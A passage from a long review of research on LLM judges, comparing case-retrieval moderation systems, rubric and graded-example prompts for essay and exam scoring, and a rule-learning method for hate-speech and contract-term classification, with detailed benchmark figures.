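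| Fine-tuning | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 62.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 64.3 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 68.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a published result. It gives the recall each method would have if it kept applying the old policy. Four-fifths of the posts keep their labels, so each method would do as well on those as before. On the remaining fifth, it would be right only when an old mistake matched the new label. If mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong levels, Class-RAG's figure is 0.8 × 78.6 + 0.2 × (100 − 78.6) ÷ 3 = 64.3. The calculation also assumes that the four levels are about equally common and that the changed posts are no harder than the rest.

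Llama Guard applies fixed categories and the outdated library kept its old labels, so neither adapted to the revision. Both scored within half a point of their estimates. Fine-tuning and Class-RAG ended only two or three points above their estimates, so most of their decline is what one would expect from judges given no information about the revision. CaseLaw ended almost 15 points above its estimate.

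CaseLaw's recall on high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, a drop that the averages don't show, while its recall on mid-risk posts rose from 81.0% to 85.4%. One possible reason for the drop is that downgraded cases now outvote similar high-risk cases, although the set of high-risk posts also changed with the policy.

### Which rivals received the new policy

The outdated library was a baseline designed to perform poorly. Its 11-point drop shows, unsurprisingly, that old precedents mislead a judge after the policy changes. Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on the new labels.

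Class-RAG is the most important system to compare with CaseLaw because its library is just as easy to edit. Lu and colleagues call the library "editable" but do not say whether they relabelled it. If they did not, the comparison after the policy revision is between an updated CaseLaw and an outdated Class-RAG.

Class-RAG might have struggled even with a relabelled library. Chen and colleagues swapped the safe and unsafe labels on every example in the library and removed the accompanying explanations. The model then changed its verdict on 99.49% of safe prompts but only 12.29% of unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the model that reads the examples. An exemption would require the kind of change that this model usually failed to make, from risky to less risky. However, the swapped labels presented plainly harmful prompts as safe, and a model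 that rejects those labels might still accept that a post about heartbreak is harmless.

Class-RAG's decline could be explained by a library of examples that wasn't updated for the new policy, or by a model that kept applying the old policy despite updated examples. The published figures don't show which happened. The results under the old policy are a fairer comparison of the two designs, and there CaseLaw led by about five points on both precision and recall.

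The judge with policy text alone has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues gave it "policy information", but in an appendix they describe the exemption rules as "used only to construct the policy-change evaluation setting". Read literally, this means the judge never saw the exemptions. But they may mean only the notes recording which posts were exempt, which no method received. The judge's recall after the revision, 46.1%, is about midway between the estimate for no adaptation and its old score, so it doesn't show which reading is right.

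The judge was also weak under the old policy. It was right about half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing among the four risk levels. The paper prints only a two-sentence definition of each level. If the judge received little more than that, we can't infer much from its score about how well a detailed rubric could work.

### How well judges follow a revised text

Other experiments test this ability directly, and Xiaohongshu's model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, does badly in one of them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with changing written policies, so the same image might be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for families. A judge gets credit only if it judges the image correctly under both policies. Qwen scored 18.6%, or 29.8% when it reasoned before answering, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%.

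Training helps considerably. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on matched prompts in which one policy permits an image and another blocks it, and it scored 72.1%. On policies absent from its training data, the model still judged more pairs correctly than Gemini, but its F1 was lower (67.0 against 74.2).

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, also reports that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that an untrained judge will change its verdicts. Its developers edited existing rules, such as by adding exemptions, and recomputed the correct label for each example. Under changing rules, the trained model was 74.2% accurate and an ordinary Qwen model was 64.7% accurate. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used a related method they call contradictory example training to make a small model interpret the policy it is given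 instead of memorizing one standard.

Some general models need no such training. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a specialized judge with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 of 88.2 on policies held out from its training, while Gemma 4, a larger general model, reached 88.8. These scores can't be compared with CaseLaw's because the tasks differ, but they make it unlikely that 46% is near the limit for a judge that reads a revised policy.

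The tests of written policies also have an advantage, though, because Song and colleagues computed the correct labels by applying explicit rules to facts about each image. The policy text therefore contains everything a judge needs. Xiaohongshu's moderators may have relied on shared habits that no policy document records, which a judge can pick up from past cases but not from a rewritten clause.

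### What the relabelling costs

CaseLaw, which Lu and colleagues describe as "training-free", avoids training only when it is updated. It starts with 40,000 labelled cases and an extractor trained on another 100,000 annotated posts. Its performance depends heavily on the size of the case library: under the original policy, its macro-F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. Fine-tuning scored about 77, so a platform with only a few thousand labelled posts would have no reason to expect CaseLaw to do better.

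If the library changed in the same proportion as the whole dataset, the revision affected about 8,000 of its cases. Correcting them at one minute each would take a moderator 133 hours, plus the time spent checking cases that need no change. Lu and colleagues propose finding the affected cases with keyword searches and with example posts that illustrate the new rule. They do not report what share of the affected cases this method finds. In the experiment, the moderators had already labelled all 50,000 posts under both policies, so the researchers could update the library without missing any affected cases. The small loss after the revision may therefore be a best case.

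The corrected labels could also be used to retrain a classifier. CaseLaw avoids the training run and the release of a new model, but moderators still have to correct the labels. It may save little computing, since Chen and colleagues trained their classifier in under 3.5 hours of processor time. It saves more waiting, as they estimate that a full retraining cycle takes days to weeks and a library update takes minutes to hours. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids both retraining and relabelling. It retrieves passages of the policy instead of past cases, so an update to the text takes effect at once.

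A smaller platform could skip the special extractor. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol doing the extraction instead, precision on safe posts fell from 85.3% to 80.0% and recall on violations from 94.9% to 92.8%. Consistency suffered more, because GPT-6.1-sol wrote slightly different extracts each time. Over five runs, the five nearest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of violations, while with NoteCap they never changed. The vote is simple arithmetic, so any variation between runs in CaseLaw must come from the extraction or the search.

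Exemptions are also easier for CaseLaw to handle than some other policy changes. They apply to posts that the platform used to penalize, so the library already holds thousands of examples to relabel. A ban on an entirely new behaviour would have few or no precedents. A written rule would apply from the first day, but with CaseLaw the new posts would match irrelevant cases or go to human review until moderators had labelled some.

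The frozen extractor sets another limit. The four exemptions depend on a post's tone, its subject and whether its author generalizes, and NoteCap's fields can capture all three. If a new rule depended on whether the author had been paid, and the extract left that out, posts that differed only in payment would look identical to the system, and relabelling could not separate them. Both limits follow from the design, but Lu and colleagues did not test either one.

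### Why similar cases helped here

On Bluesky, giving models the most similar past decisions made them flag far more safe posts. On Xiaohongshu, similar cases helped even when given to a language model. Under the old policy, retrieved examples raised the Qwen model's average recall from 49.8% to 64.9%. No experiment has varied all the differences between the two systems, so any explanation for the different results is partly inference, though some parts of it have better evidence than others.

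The best-supported factor is how similarity is defined. The Bluesky researchers compared whole posts, which can match because they share a subject or a style. Lu and colleagues also tried this on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, and identified only 68.8% of the safe ones and 64.6% of the unsafe ones. Comparing NoteCap's extracts, which reflect the features moderators care about, raised these figures to 88.0% and 85.2%.

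The mix of labels among the examples also affects accuracy. In the Bluesky prompts, violations outnumbered safe posts by between two and nine to one, regardless of the new post. CaseLaw takes the nearest cases from a balanced library, whatever their label. When the most common label was made eight times as frequent as the rarest, macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3. Near-duplicates caused a similar drop, because a cluster of almost identical cases can outweigh all the others. Class-RAG controls the mix by always showing two safe and two violating examples.

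Voting probably helps too. Under the old policy, CaseLaw averaged 83.9% recall and the Qwen model with retrieved examples averaged 64.9%, though both started from the same library. A language model's built-in notion of harm can affect its judgment, and it can give one alarming example too much weight, while a vote counts each eligible case once. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because CaseLaw also used thresholds and the paper doesn't report how many examples the Qwen model was given.

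The thresholds should keep distant cases from influencing the verdict, and the Bluesky prompts had no such protection. Lu and colleagues never ran CaseLaw without the thresholds, so it is unknown how much they help. Label quality is also a plausible cause, though nobody tested its effect. Xiaohongshu's moderators labelled both the library and the test posts under one standard, whereas Bluesky's past decisions often conflicted with the annotators' verdicts.

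Part of the contrast may come from the test posts. Nearly all of Bluesky's random posts were safe, so flagging too many posts sharply lowered a model's precision. CaseLaw's published precision and recall on the 5,000 posts used to set thresholds are consistent only if about a quarter of those posts were safe and almost none went to human review. CaseLaw wrongly assigned a risk level to about 11% of the safe posts, but 96.3% of its flags were still correct because violations were so common. If only 2.7% of posts were violations, as in the random Bluesky sample, the same error rates would make about four in five flags wrong. The real share of wrong flags would probably be lower, because everyday posts about food or travel should be easier to clear than posts about men and women, but Lu and colleagues did not test CaseLaw on ordinary traffic.

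## Essay and exam grading: what scored sample answers add to a rubric

Exam graders, like moderators, may rely on unwritten habits. One remedy is to give them scored sample answers as well as a rubric. For the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition to automate essay scoring, organizers released more than 21,000 student essays on eight topics, scored by trained graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses three of the eight sets. The graders' instructions for those sets contained between 10 and 18 sample essays.

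Essay and exam grading is the best setting for measuring what rubrics and graded examples each contribute. Many human scores are available, often from several people for the same answer, and researchers can give a judge model the graders' own instructions with one part removed, such as the scored sample answers.

### Taking out the examples or the detail

Ryan Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) report the most direct test in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*. They built a judge for healthcare admissions interviews, in which candidates describe how they would handle a difficult situation, then tried the same method on two ASAP sets, one of seventh-graders' essays about patience and one of tenth-graders' essays about laughter. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored each quality of an essay, such as organization or word choice, in a separate call. The prompt contained ASAP's detailed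 rubric for that quality and three sample essays with low, medium and high scores.

The researchers then tested one version without the three essays and another with the essays but a generic rubric. For the laughter essays, the generic rubric describes top work on every trait as "highly insightful, skillful, and flawless in its execution of this trait". The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over the traits.

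| Prompt | Patience essays | Laughter essays |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric and three scored essays | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Generic rubric and three scored essays | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Detailed rubric, no scored essays | 0.508 | 0.503 |
| Two human graders compared with each other | 0.620 | 0.530 |

Removing the examples lowered performance by 0.130 on the patience essays and 0.160 on the laughter essays, while using the generic rubric lowered it by 0.077 and 0.120. Performance fell more without the examples for eight of the ten qualities scored across the two sets. The exceptions were ideas in the patience essays and organization in the laughter essays.

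The test somewhat favours the examples, because the researchers removed them completely but left a vague rubric with labelled score levels. Removing the whole rubric might have hurt grading more. The researchers also didn't test a prompt that lacked both the examples and the rubric detail, so the results don't show how much the two overlap. But each one improved a prompt that already contained the other, which is the best evidence in these studies for using both.

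### Learning the scale and learning the ranking

Scored examples could help a judge by showing where marks usually fall on the scale or by showing what separates a better answer from a worse one. The difference matters because rescaling the scores can also correct a judge that marks too generously. Ryan Huynh and his co-authors found that their judge tended to score interviews too high, so the examples probably improved kappa partly by lowering its marks.

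Jessica Huynh's team used Kendall's tau, which is unaffected by this kind of error. It compares the judge's ranking of every pair of essays with the human ranking, and is 1 if the rankings always match and about 0 if they are unrelated. A judge that gives every essay one mark too many has a lower kappa but still has a tau of 1.

Her team took rubrics that score separate qualities without sample essays and added three scored essays, plus extra context where the dataset had any. OpenAI's GPT-4o then ranked essays more like human graders did on all 13 combinations of essay set and quality. Tau rose by between 0.012 and 0.110, averaging about 0.05. A simple correction for generous marking could not have produced this gain, so the additions also helped the model tell better essays from worse ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the context.

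The same additions did little for Llama 3.1 70B. Its tau rose significantly on two of the 13 combinations, fell significantly on three and did not change clearly on the other eight. Llama had less to gain because it already agreed with people about as well without examples as GPT-4o did with examples. On word choice, for example, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Examples may therefore help most when a judge applies the rubric poorly without them, and a developer who switches models should check whether they still help.

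### Yes-or-no criteria in a chemistry exam

Compliance verdicts are usually yes or no, so grading in RiceChem, a set of 1,240 answers to four college chemistry questions, is closer to compliance checking than marking essays on a scale is. Human graders decided whether each RiceChem answer met criteria such as "energy levels of an electron are quantized". In *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source toolkit for judging with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make 819 of these decisions. It matched the human graders on 639 (78.0%) when given only the criteria and on 661 (80.7%) when also given five graded examples.

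The examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 22. Each student's answer accounts for six to eight decisions, so the decisions aren't independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim statistical significance for that reason. The gain looks much smaller than the one on ASAP essays, although accuracy and kappa aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no criterion has no scale for the model to learn from the examples.

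Some of the remaining errors seem to come from the rubric's wording. Two questions each have separate criteria for full and partial explanations, such as "Correctly explains" and "Partially explains" the link between potential energy and ionization energy. Read literally, a full explanation also meets the partial criterion. But the graders marked 41.9% of answers as full explanations and only 17.1% as partial ones, so they must have used "partially" to mean "only partially". The judge saw each criterion in a separate call and apparently read it literally. In a second run with five examples, it matched the graders on 5 of 32 decisions about the partial criterion for this link and 14 of 31 about the other question's partial criterion.

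Those two criteria account for 63 of the 819 decisions in that run but 44 of the 156 errors. Adding "but not fully" to each might correct more decisions than the five examples did, although nobody has tested this. The examples contained the same information, since some of them could show a full explanation marked "no" on the partial criterion. But a judge would have to notice that pattern and work out the reason for it, which the rubric can state directly.

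Rao and Callison-Burch also tested judges of chatbot conversations without the examples. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, and rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well examples convey a human standard.

### Illustrations inside a criterion

A rubric can also include examples within its criteria. "Cites a relevant law" might become "Cites a relevant law (e.g., the Clean Air Act)". This narrows the meaning of a vague term in a few words, but it is not a graded example because it shows no complete answer and no verdict.

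Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested how adding short illustrations to grading criteria affects the agreement between judge models and human annotators. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and nine annotators used them to judge 303 long reports written by AI research assistants.

| Assistant that wrote the reports | Criteria without illustrations | With illustrations | With a model's elaboration |
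|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

In the paper's table, adding illustrations raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points for yes-or-no verdicts, although the text reports a benefit of 3–4%. When the judge could also answer "partially satisfied", the gains were 2.5 to 3.6 points. The gains are small but occurred in all six comparisons, and the illustrations take little effort to write and can be reused with the rubric when a developer changes models.

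Offering the "partially satisfied" verdict lowered agreement much more, to between 0.52 and 0.57. Part of the drop is because three categories are harder to match than two. But "partially" had no fixed meaning in RiceChem either, and a rubric that uses the word needs to define where partial satisfaction begins and ends.

The last column shows agreement after a language model rewrote each criterion, adding its own qualifiers and examples. Agreement fell by 19 to 22 points on yes-or-no verdicts and by 15 to 19 with three categories. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer wording changed what the criteria meant. For example, if the model rewrites an expert's "recent evidence" as "at least two peer-reviewed studies from the past three years", the judge can follow the new wording exactly and still disagree with the annotators.

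### Rubrics that models rewrite

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of turning a rubric into a prompt, with five models on four expert-graded datasets. Two of the methods each suited only some of the datasets. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

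| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One call per item on a checklist | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Prompt tuned by software | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

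The plain rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and tied for lowest in one more. On the essays, though, the plain and rewritten rubrics had errors within 0.006 of each other for four of the five models. Much of the plain rubric's advantage comes from the harmful requests and the DNA tasks, where the alternatives sometimes did very badly.

Those failures may have little to do with complexity itself. With the tuned prompt, four models had the same error on the DNA tasks, 0.188, which would happen if the prompt led each model to give every attempt the same score. The rewritten rubric for harmful requests shows a similar pattern, with four models at 0.436 or 0.437. Testing a prompt on a few human-scored items would catch a failure this bad.

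The RAND report's main finding, that the plain rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects the difference between models. The comparison is with weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus (an older open model trained for evaluation), which also used a plain rubric.

No method in the study gave the judge human-scored answers. The tuning software could add examples, but GPT-4.1 wrote them to match a target score, a second model checked them, and an expert then looked through the set for wrong labels. Dev and colleagues therefore make a good case against elaborate rewriting by a model, but their results aren't evidence against graded examples.

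The checklist method, which makes a separate call for each item, is the one alternative with a clear use. On the biology answers, it lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped the two "mini" models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it. Jessica Huynh's team found a larger benefit when judges checked whether a text followed its instructions. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with a separate call for each yes-or-no question and 0.167 with all the questions in one call, where it tended to answer "yes" to everything. Results on essays were less consistent, and GPT-4o sometimes did better when it scored all the qualities together.

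A model can also write a rubric from scratch, using answers that people have already scored. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of each score level for four sets of short exam answers that lacked them. They gave the model the question, the reference answers and up to ten student answers per level. One question was why a voltmeter reads 1.5 volts between two points in a circuit, and the correct explanation is that a gap separates them. A student who answered that the two terminals are connected scored 0. One who mentioned a gap without giving its location scored 1, and one who placed the gap between terminal one and the battery's positive terminal scored 2.

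Answers that score 2 differ from those that score 1 by giving the location of the gap. GPT-4o mini wrote instead that middling answers don't properly connect the gap to the voltage reading, but the top answer doesn't mention the voltage either. It also credited the worst answers with "a basic recognition of the connection" between the terminals, although the point is that they aren't connected. A judge that followed this rubric closely could give a wrong answer partial credit.

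This result comes from a single question and from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so a current model might well do better. But the rubric reads fluently, and an editor who hadn't compared it with the scored answers wouldn't notice a problem from its wording. Clarifying a rubric without any human labels carries a related risk. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that this made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

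### How many examples, and which ones

Ryan Huynh's team tried 23 sets of examples for one interview question about consoling a grieving friend. Llama 3.1 405B scored nine criteria at once on a seven-point scale. With no examples, its average weighted kappa was 0.215. The table shows how kappa changed with the number of examples and their scores.

| Number of examples | All low | All medium | All high | Best mixed set |
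|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.263 | 0.257 | – |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.299 | 0.280 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.274 | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.329 |

The best set had one low, one medium and one high example, and the researchers conclude that balance is essential. The table only partly supports this, because low examples beat high ones in every row, and three low examples (0.329) did better than one low and two high (0.313). We would expect this if the judge marks too generously, since low examples lower its scores. A judge that marks too harshly might benefit more from high examples, so a developer needs some human-scored answers to find out which way the judge errs.

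The researchers also conclude that three examples are the limit. They noticed that with four or more, the judge's scores leaned strongly towards the score of the last example. However, three of the four sets in the last row contain only one kind of example, so they test imbalance as much as number. The mixed set of four had a lower kappa than the best set of three but a slightly smaller squared error (1.16 against 1.17), which is weak evidence for a sharp limit.

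Other tasks show no such limit. In a separate run on RiceChem, Gemini 3 Flash was 77.2% accurate with no examples, 79.0% with three, 80.0% with five, 79.7% with ten and 80.8% with twenty, so half of the gain came from the first three examples. On the ASAP essays, Jessica Huynh's team replaced the graders' 10 to 18 sample essays with three. GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one essay set and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third.

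The first two of those essay sets, but not the third, came with explanations of the sample scores. These explanations may have made the longer prompts useful. But the third set was also the only one with a rubric written for its particular question, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The evidence on example order is weaker. The finding about the last example comes from a general observation, and every set in the interview study's results lists its examples from low to high. A test would give the judge the same examples in several orders and count how many scores change. Until a developer has tested a particular judge this way, varying the order between calls is safer than ending every prompt with the same high-scoring answer.

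Using the most similar past answers as examples worked less well than using a fixed set, as on Bluesky. The three most similar interview responses gave a kappa of 0.292, compared with 0.363 for the fixed low, medium and high examples. Of all the human ratings, 85% were a 4, 5 or 6, so searching for similar responses mostly returned good ones and gave the judge few examples of weak ones. When the researchers swapped one fixed example for a similarly scored response that was closer to the one being graded, kappa partly recovered, to 0.329.

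Answers can also seem similar because they share a subject, even when they differ in merit. When the same team used an embedding model to group sentences from the interviews, moving towards the grieving friend and walking away from the friend ended up in the same group. Both are about distance, but only moving towards the friend shows empathy. The team did not try Xiaohongshu's method of comparing extracts of the relevant features.

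### Trained scorers and new questions

A model trained on many scored answers can beat a prompted judge when the questions stay the same. On RiceChem, a small language model trained on the graders' decisions reached 86.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.7% when given five examples. On the ASAP essays, a prompted Llama 4 Maverick scored lower than a trained scorer on essays about patience (0.638 against 0.749) and about the same on essays about laughter (0.663 against 0.658).

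Training did much worse than prompting on the interviews. The best trained model reached an average kappa of 0.316, while Llama 4 Maverick, prompted with three examples per criterion, reached 0.621. However, the team had only 1,001 responses, a fifth of which it set aside for testing, and it trained much smaller models than the one it prompted. The result is useful to anyone with a similar amount of data and budget, but it doesn't show that prompting is better in general.

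Rubric text helps a model less once it has trained on labeled answers to a question. The rubric is the same for every answer to that question, so it can't help the model tell two answers apart unless it adds something the model hasn't already learned from the labels. It should matter more on a new question, for which the model has no labels. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of using the rubric in trained scorers. One adds the text to the input of an ordinary classifier, and the other scores each level's description as a candidate answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the second design led by 1.0 point of macro-F1 on new answers to familiar statistics questions, and by 6.1 points on unfamiliar science questions. But with a Mistral model of similar size, the ordinary classifier did better on three of the test sets, including one with unfamiliar questions.

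The same researchers trained models on three English exams and tested them on exams that were not in the training data. The table gives macro-F1 for the Llama model.

| Model | English statistics exam | German exam | Portuguese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given the rubric | 49.1 | 55.3 | 36.4 |
| Trained on other exams to write a score | 71.2 | 39.6 | 35.1 |
| Trained on other exams to compare level descriptions | 71.3 | 56.7 | 48.2 |

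Training on other exams greatly improved results on the English exam. On the German exam, the model trained to write a score did much worse than the untrained model, and on the Portuguese exam it did no better. The version in the last row reads each level's description separately, so the number and order of levels in the training exams affect it less. It did at least as well as the untrained model on all three exams. Models trained on the exams themselves still did far better, scoring close to 90 on the statistics exam and close to 70 on the other two.

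A model trained on graded answers can perform poorly on a new question, even one from the same course. Rao and Callison-Burch reprint an earlier result in which the small RiceChem model trained on three of the four questions and then graded the fourth. Its accuracy fell to between 60.6% and 68.7%, below the 70.9% that GPT-4 achieved across the questions without such training. The model scored 60.6% on the question about why matter consists of atoms, where marking every criterion as met would have scored about 85% because most students met most of the criteria.

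Examples in a prompt also seem to transfer only partly. Jessica Huynh's team tested judges on whether texts followed instructions, using examples drawn from other instructions. On overall scores from 1 to 5, adding three examples raised agreement (tau) from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, though neither gain was statistically significant. On yes-or-no questions written for each instruction, the examples made almost no difference to GPT-4o (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's agreement. Examples from other instructions can't show how to apply a criterion they were never scored on, though they can still show what a 3 looks like on a general scale.

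A new question therefore needs its own scored answers. Ryan Huynh's team used three examples per criterion, chosen from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the human scores, so people have to score a much larger batch of answers before they can pick the examples.

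## Hate speech and contract terms: turning labelled errors into written rules

GPT-4o mini wrote a rubric from scored exam answers that was fluent but got the circuit question wrong. LEDGER, a method published in November 2026, tests its written rules against the labelled items. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) start with a judge model that has only a written policy and collect the items it gets wrong. A stronger model turns these errors into about ten extra rules. The judge then uses the policy and the rules, without seeing any labelled items.

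LEDGER falls between a rubric and graded examples. It turns people's verdicts into written rules for the judge, which an editor can read and change. The method uses 240 or 480 labelled items to write the rules and another 100 or 200 to help choose between drafts.

### Where the policy text runs out

Badhe and Tiwari's main test uses *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The judge's policy has about one sentence per category. It defines hate speech as attacking or demeaning people for a protected characteristic such as religion, offensive posts as containing profanity or insults that don't target such a characteristic, and everything else as normal.

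With this policy, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly classified 60.2% of 500 test posts. Of these posts, 137 mentioned a protected group but were not hate speech according to the annotators, and the judge labelled 56 of them (40.9%) as hate speech. One-sentence definitions don't settle common cases, such as a slur used among friends who belong to the group, or a quotation of someone else's abuse. Badhe and Tiwari suggest that in these cases the judge relies on associations between keywords and hatred that it learned in training.

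The same thing happened with contracts. Given a policy based on the EU's directive on unfair consumer terms, the judge found 162 of 171 unfair clauses in online terms of service, but also flagged 74 of 179 fair ones.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also argues that a policy in a prompt is too unstable to use alone. Better rules would not fix some of the problems it cites, such as users hiding instructions in their posts.

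A longer policy also makes it harder to find the rule that applies. *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 318 simulated conversations at airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres. For each of the agent's turns, a judge had to name the governing guideline and decide whether the agent had broken it. GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got every turn right in 49% to 57%. Matching a turn to the wrong guideline accounted for 57% of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 70% of the violations it missed. The test is harder than ordinary calls because the researchers kept violations that another judge model had overlooked. After training on 1,400 labelled airline examples, a small model, Qwen3-8B, went from getting every turn right in under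 2% of conversations to between 39% and 51%, even though it had no training examples from the other two industries.

### Exceptions, limits and rule numbers

LEDGER first runs the judge on the labelled items with only the policy. The rule-writing model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the main experiment, then receives the judge's errors, a sample of its correct verdicts, and any annotator notes. It writes two kinds of rule for each section of the policy: exceptions, which describe items that look like violations but are harmless or less serious, and violation rules, which describe items that do break the policy. The judge is told to check the exceptions first. Every rule also includes a limit that begins "do not apply when".

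One learned exception, S2.B1, classifies profanity as normal when people use it "for emotional emphasis, self-deprecation, playful affection" and similar purposes. It excludes language "weaponized to insult or demean a targeted individual".

Under the policy alone, an invented post such as "Lost my damn keys again" counts as offensive because it uses profanity about a situation. With the rules, the judge first checks whether the post mentions a protected group. It doesn't, so the judge skips the hate-speech rules and turns to the exceptions for offensive posts. S2.B1 fits, and its limit doesn't apply because the post insults nobody. The judge answers "normal" and cites S2.B1. If the post were "You lost my damn keys again, you idiot", the limit would rule out S2.B1. The judge would move on to the violation rules, where S2.C1, on abusive personal insults, would make the post offensive.

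The citations allow LEDGER to keep an account for each rule. Here are three of the ten accounts from the 480 training posts:

| Rule | Errors fixed | Right verdicts broken | Stayed right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2.B1: profanity that attacks nobody is normal | 19 | 3 | 23 | 2 |
| S1.B4: grievances and stereotypes about a group are offensive, not hate speech | 16 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| S1.C1: severe slurs used with malice are hate speech | 3 | 2 | 93 | 19 |

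LEDGER locks a rule against further changes if it passes two main tests. The judge must reach the right verdict on at least 80% of the posts where it cites the rule, and at least 80% of the verdicts that the rule fixes or breaks must be fixes. The rule also must not cause a net increase in posts about protected groups being wrongly labelled as hate speech. LEDGER deletes rules that the judge never cites and most rules that do net harm. It sends the remaining unlocked rules back to the rule-writing model, along with the posts they caused the judge to get wrong, so that the model can tighten the rules' limits.

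Only S2.B1 qualified for locking. S1.B4 was cited for 63 posts, 33 of which had the wrong verdict, but it stayed in the final set because it corrected twice as many verdicts as it made wrong.

As on Bluesky, the rule a judge cites may not have produced its verdict. But Badhe and Tiwari found that editing or deleting a rule mainly changed verdicts where the judge had cited it, so the citations are at least useful for maintaining the rules.

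### Why a plain list of corrections backfires

Every added rule can do harm as well as good, and the arithmetic is simple:

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − right verdicts broken) ÷ number of items

With the policy alone, the judge was right on 301 of the 500 hate-speech test posts, or 60.2%. Adding the ten rules corrected 79 of the 199 errors but made 37 correct verdicts wrong, a net gain of 42 posts that raised accuracy to 68.6%.

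In a test reported in an appendix, the rule-writing model saw only the errors and wrote a plain list of rules, without an order or limits. The list fixed 89 errors, more than LEDGER did, but made 96 correct verdicts wrong. Accuracy fell to 58.8%.

Suppose the judge wrongly calls "Off to the beach with my gay friends" hate speech. A model that sees only this error might write the rule "Casual posts that mention gay people are normal." That rule also fits a casual post that mocks gay people, which the judge had correctly called hate speech. The list of errors doesn't show this problem because it leaves out every post the judge got right. If another rule makes mockery of a group hate speech, both rules fit the mocking post and the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

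With the plain list, the judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 137 posts, compared with 23 with LEDGER. But its F1 for hate speech also fell, from 72.0 to 57.7, so it was probably missing much of the real hate speech.

This was the worst result for plain lists on the hate-speech posts. Badhe and Tiwari tried two rule-writing models with three judges, and the plain list had a higher macro-F1 than the policy alone in all six combinations. On posts with implied social bias, a plain list raised accuracy by four points but lowered macro-F1 by five.

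Another comparison in the appendix casts doubt on how much LEDGER's structure adds. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote a whole set of rules over three rounds, using both the judge's errors and its correct verdicts. The rewritten rules fixed 68 errors and made 27 correct verdicts wrong. Their accuracy was 68.4%, with one fewer post judged correctly than under LEDGER. (Automatic prompt optimisation failed badly on some tasks in RAND's comparison, but it worked here.) Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from showing the rule-writing model what the judge already gets right. LEDGER had a clearer advantage in false accusations, with 23 against 38 for the rewritten rules.

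The cycle of locking and repairing contributed nothing to the main result, because the best set of hate-speech rules came from the first round. With half as many labelled posts, however, the cycle raised macro-F1 from 60.5 to 65.4.

### Results on three datasets

| | Hate speech | Implied social bias | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 500 | 350 | 350 |
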